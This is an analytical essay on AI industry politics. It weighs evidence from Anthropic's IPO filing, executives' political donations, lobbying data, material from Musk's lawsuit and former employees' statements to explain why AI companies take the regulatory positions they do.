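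A company going public has almost no reason to leave remote risks out of its filing. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, said that sprawling lists of risks are common (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning on such a list shows that the company's lawyers could imagine a lawsuit over the event, but not how likely the company thinks the event is.

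*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company acknowledges concern "within our organization" that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That wording is milder than what some of its staff say in public. The State of AI pointed out that hostile senators and plaintiffs' lawyers could quote the filing if it described the danger as Anthropic's researchers do, but that playing the danger down would contradict Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and had spoken out under his own name.

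The most useful parts of a prospectus are therefore those a cautious lawyer wouldn't add routinely, such as figures, past events and the company's plans.

### What Anthropic told investors about politics

In its prospectus of 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that its policy positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". The possible consequences it lists include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays these passages from Politico and Axios. It adds that Anthropic told investors it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, expected to continue, and did not promise to change course.

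That plan is better evidence than the warnings, because a company that wanted to please the administration could have told investors it was trying to repair the relationship and left out its advocacy. But the election was eight days away, so a company hoping to please a Democratic Congress also had a reason to stay outspoken.

Anthropic also disclosed that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue (Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, carrying a Reuters report). Based on its 2025 revenue, that is less than $46 million. Testing the accommodation explanation requires knowing how much each company stood to lose by defying Washington, and by this measure Anthropic stood to lose little.

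The same filing shows why the measure is too narrow. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. An official who can block new models can therefore threaten most of the company's sales, even if the government buys almost nothing. Anthropic also warned that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead private customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

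These passages are some evidence against a purely commercial motive, since Anthropic admits that its advocacy could cost it money. But risk factors cover only what could go wrong, so they wouldn't show how much the advocacy is worth if it also attracts customers or researchers.

### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. The delayed pretraining run that Tech Trenches found in the same filing is consistent with this, because a company can postpone one run without accepting a general slowdown.

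Anthropic's prospectus also warns that AI-assisted research could produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported. A company that believed this would want more time, and a company that earns most of its revenue from its newest models would want its rivals to wait as well. The updated-beliefs and commercial explanations therefore both predict that such a company would ask for a rule that binds everyone.

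The explanations would be easier to tell apart if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Its IPO filing identifies who can pause a release, and in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether that authority survives such a miss. If Anthropic still held back a finished model, the commercial explanation would have trouble accounting for it.

OpenAI has not yet published a comparable prospectus, which is unfortunate because its position changed more than Anthropic's. When it publishes one, it will have to tell investors whether the binding rules it now asks for could hurt its business.

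### Donations and political groups

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Leading the Future | $25 million | Supports candidates who favour light national rules over state laws |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Supports candidates who favour AI safeguards |
| Meta | Its own groups, including the American Technology Excellence Project | $65 million, as reported in early 2026 | Support candidates friendly to the industry in state elections |

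Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is its other main backer. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI says it doesn't fund such groups itself, and Brockman has reportedly withdrawn from a pledge to give more.

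Brockman's personal donation is uncertain evidence of OpenAI's position. He is the company's president and co-founder and owns a large stake in it, so a law that reduced its value would cost him a great deal. His donation also lets OpenAI benefit from the group's work without being named as a donor. But he may hold strong views of his own, and OpenAI's other executives may not share them.

Suppose the president of a company that opposed state rules had a 30 per cent chance of funding such a group, and the president of a company that accepted them had a 10 per cent chance. The donation would then be three times as likely if OpenAI opposed the rules. That is about 5 decibels of evidence on Fairfield and Charman's scale, which is enough to count but far from decisive.

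In 2025, when Brockman gave the money, OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws. By June 2026 it was endorsing the RAISE Act. Brockman's withdrawal matched this shift, which makes the link between the two slightly more believable. But he could have withdrawn because the donation was embarrassing OpenAI, in which case the withdrawal would be weak evidence of what either of them wanted.

Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. This gift fits accommodation better than the gift to Leading the Future does, since its main use is to please Trump. Both gifts are limited as evidence about OpenAI because the Brockmans gave their own money.

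Anthropic's gift came from the company itself, so it is better evidence of a corporate position. The $20 million was a small sum for Anthropic, enough to pay for roughly ten hours of its computing in the first half of 2026. Giving it was risky mainly because it went to opponents of the administration's approach during the dispute with the Pentagon. A commercial motive could also explain the gift, since it supported candidates who would regulate Anthropic's rivals.

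Meta's spending fits the commercial explanation best. The company set up groups to support both Republicans and Democrats, and it concentrated on state elections. Meta would have had little reason to help Democrats win seats in state legislatures if it mainly wanted Trump's favour, but it would want allies in both parties if it was worried about state AI laws.

Federal lobbying totals are less informative than these donations, because spending rose at both OpenAI and Anthropic even though they took different sides on SB 1047. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000.

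### Do public positions follow the money?

If companies' public positions were simply part of their lobbying, we would expect the companies that lobby most to speak out most. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested this on 836 companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2008 and mid-2025. They used a language model to search about 52,000 news stories and press releases for statements or actions on nine partisan issues, such as climate change, immigration and abortion, and found 9,917 stances. People checked 200 of these and found that 3.5 per cent were not stances.

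The researchers compared companies of similar size in the same industry and year. A company that spent 10 per cent more on lobbying gave 3.1 per cent more in political donations, but took only 0.7 per cent more stances. They detected no link between donations and stances. Donations rose before elections and lobbying was heaviest in the middle of a presidential term. Stances followed neither pattern, and came in months when an issue was prominent in the news. Only 3 per cent of stances supported a policy by citing the company's own interests.

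The study by Conway and colleagues does not show that AI companies' positions on regulation are equally detached from lobbying. It covered issues mostly remote from companies' core business and did not include AI regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample, though Google's parent company and Microsoft were among the ten companies that took the most stances.

The study is more useful for its distinction between positions timed to the news, which look like contributions to a public debate, and positions timed to the political calendar, which look like lobbying. Most of the AI companies' statements fit the second pattern. The companies wrote about SB 1047 shortly before the final votes, answered the White House by its March 2025 deadline, and endorsed California bills that were waiting for Newsom's signature. This timing is a reason to read the statements as attempts to influence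 a particular decision, though they may still be sincere, since a company that believes in a law also has to speak before the vote.

OpenAI's September 2026 statement fits both patterns, because it followed the news of the Hugging Face attack and came eight weeks before an election.

Another finding, relevant to Brockman's donations, is that companies took more liberal stances when their leadership came to include more Democrats. Executives' personal politics therefore seem to affect what their companies say, at least on social issues.

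### What came out of Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its founding mission. His lawyers filed an email that Altman had sent Musk on 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed. In it, Altman proposed a new AI laboratory and wrote that it would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".

This counts against the theory that Altman invented his support for regulation when he testified to the Senate in 2023 and had a product to protect. But he was writing to a potential funder of the laboratory who feared AI, so he had a reason to make this promise in private too. A promise to support whatever rules exist also doesn't show which rules he thought were wise.

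The court file also includes private notes from 2017 in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He didn't write them for an audience, so they are good evidence that money mattered to him. They are less useful for explaining a change in 2025, because he already wanted to be rich when OpenAI was asking for licences.

In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small non-profit that was campaigning for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI used the subpoena to demand the group's communications about the bill. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. Calvin denied that Musk was funding it.

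Kwon's reason could explain questions about money, but it explains those about SB 53 less well. If Calvin described the subpoena accurately, OpenAI was treating supporters of the bill more aggressively than its polite letter to Newsom suggested. Calvin wanted the bill to pass, so he had an interest in saying this. Joshua Achiam, who then worked at OpenAI and had no such interest, also publicly criticised the subpoena and said he might be risking his career.

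Lawsuits produce a skewed sample of a company's records. Musk owns a rival laboratory, and his lawyers chose documents that would help him prove that OpenAI broke a promise about its non-profit. They had little reason to look for drafts of OpenAI's letters to the government.

### What insiders have said

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both resigned from OpenAI, wrote to California's leaders about the company's opposition to SB 1047. They said that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. Both wanted the bill to pass, so they weren't neutral. Kokotajlo's concern about safety is credible, because he had been prepared to give up his OpenAI shares, which he said made up most of his family's wealth, rather than promise not to criticise the company. But he and Saunders were researchers who had left before Kwon wrote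 OpenAI's letter opposing the bill, so neither was well placed to know the company's reasons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, later said he had warned the board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and that its leaders were displeased. OpenAI said the warning was not the reason for his dismissal. If he is right, OpenAI took Chinese espionage less seriously in private than it implied in its March 2025 submission. But he had a grievance, and he soon started an investment fund and became known for arguing that America must win the race with China.

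When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". One of his colleagues then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*). A researcher is much less likely to give up his job for publicity than a company is to exaggerate danger for it. Both statements suggest that fear of AI is genuine inside Anthropic, but they don't show that this fear determined what its lobbyists asked for.

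Some of Anthropic's critics claim that the company argues against regulation more firmly in private meetings than in public. Their sources are people in Washington and Brussels who won't describe specific meetings on the record. Nobody outside those meetings can check the claim, and it could rest on a few remarks about particular bills. If true, it would weaken the case that changed beliefs explain Anthropic's positions.

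### The records that are missing

All of these sources are distant from the decisions that need explaining. The records in the table would be much closer to them.

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI board papers, October 2024 to March 2025 | Whether directors discussed the election, the cost of licensing or new evidence about how rules work |
| Dated drafts of OpenAI's March 2025 submission | When testing became voluntary, and who asked for the change |
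| Notes of meetings with federal officials | Whether anyone connected testing policy with data centres, contracts or copyright |
| Instructions to lobbyists and trade associations | Whether they match the company's public position |
| OpenAI's internal risk assessments, January to June 2026 | Whether its view of the danger changed before it asked for compulsory evaluations |

The dates of the drafts matter as much as their contents. If a draft from October 2024 already made federal testing voluntary, Trump's victory didn't cause that request. If the drafts kept testing compulsory until after the election, the accommodation explanation would become much stronger, especially if someone had written in the margin that the new administration would prefer a voluntary scheme. A note that compulsory testing could no longer pass would instead support the updated-beliefs explanation, and a note about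 investors would support the commercial one.

Officials' notes may be easier to obtain than the companies' own papers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which asked for the 2025 submissions, must answer Freedom of Information Act requests, although it can withhold confidential business information and its internal deliberations.
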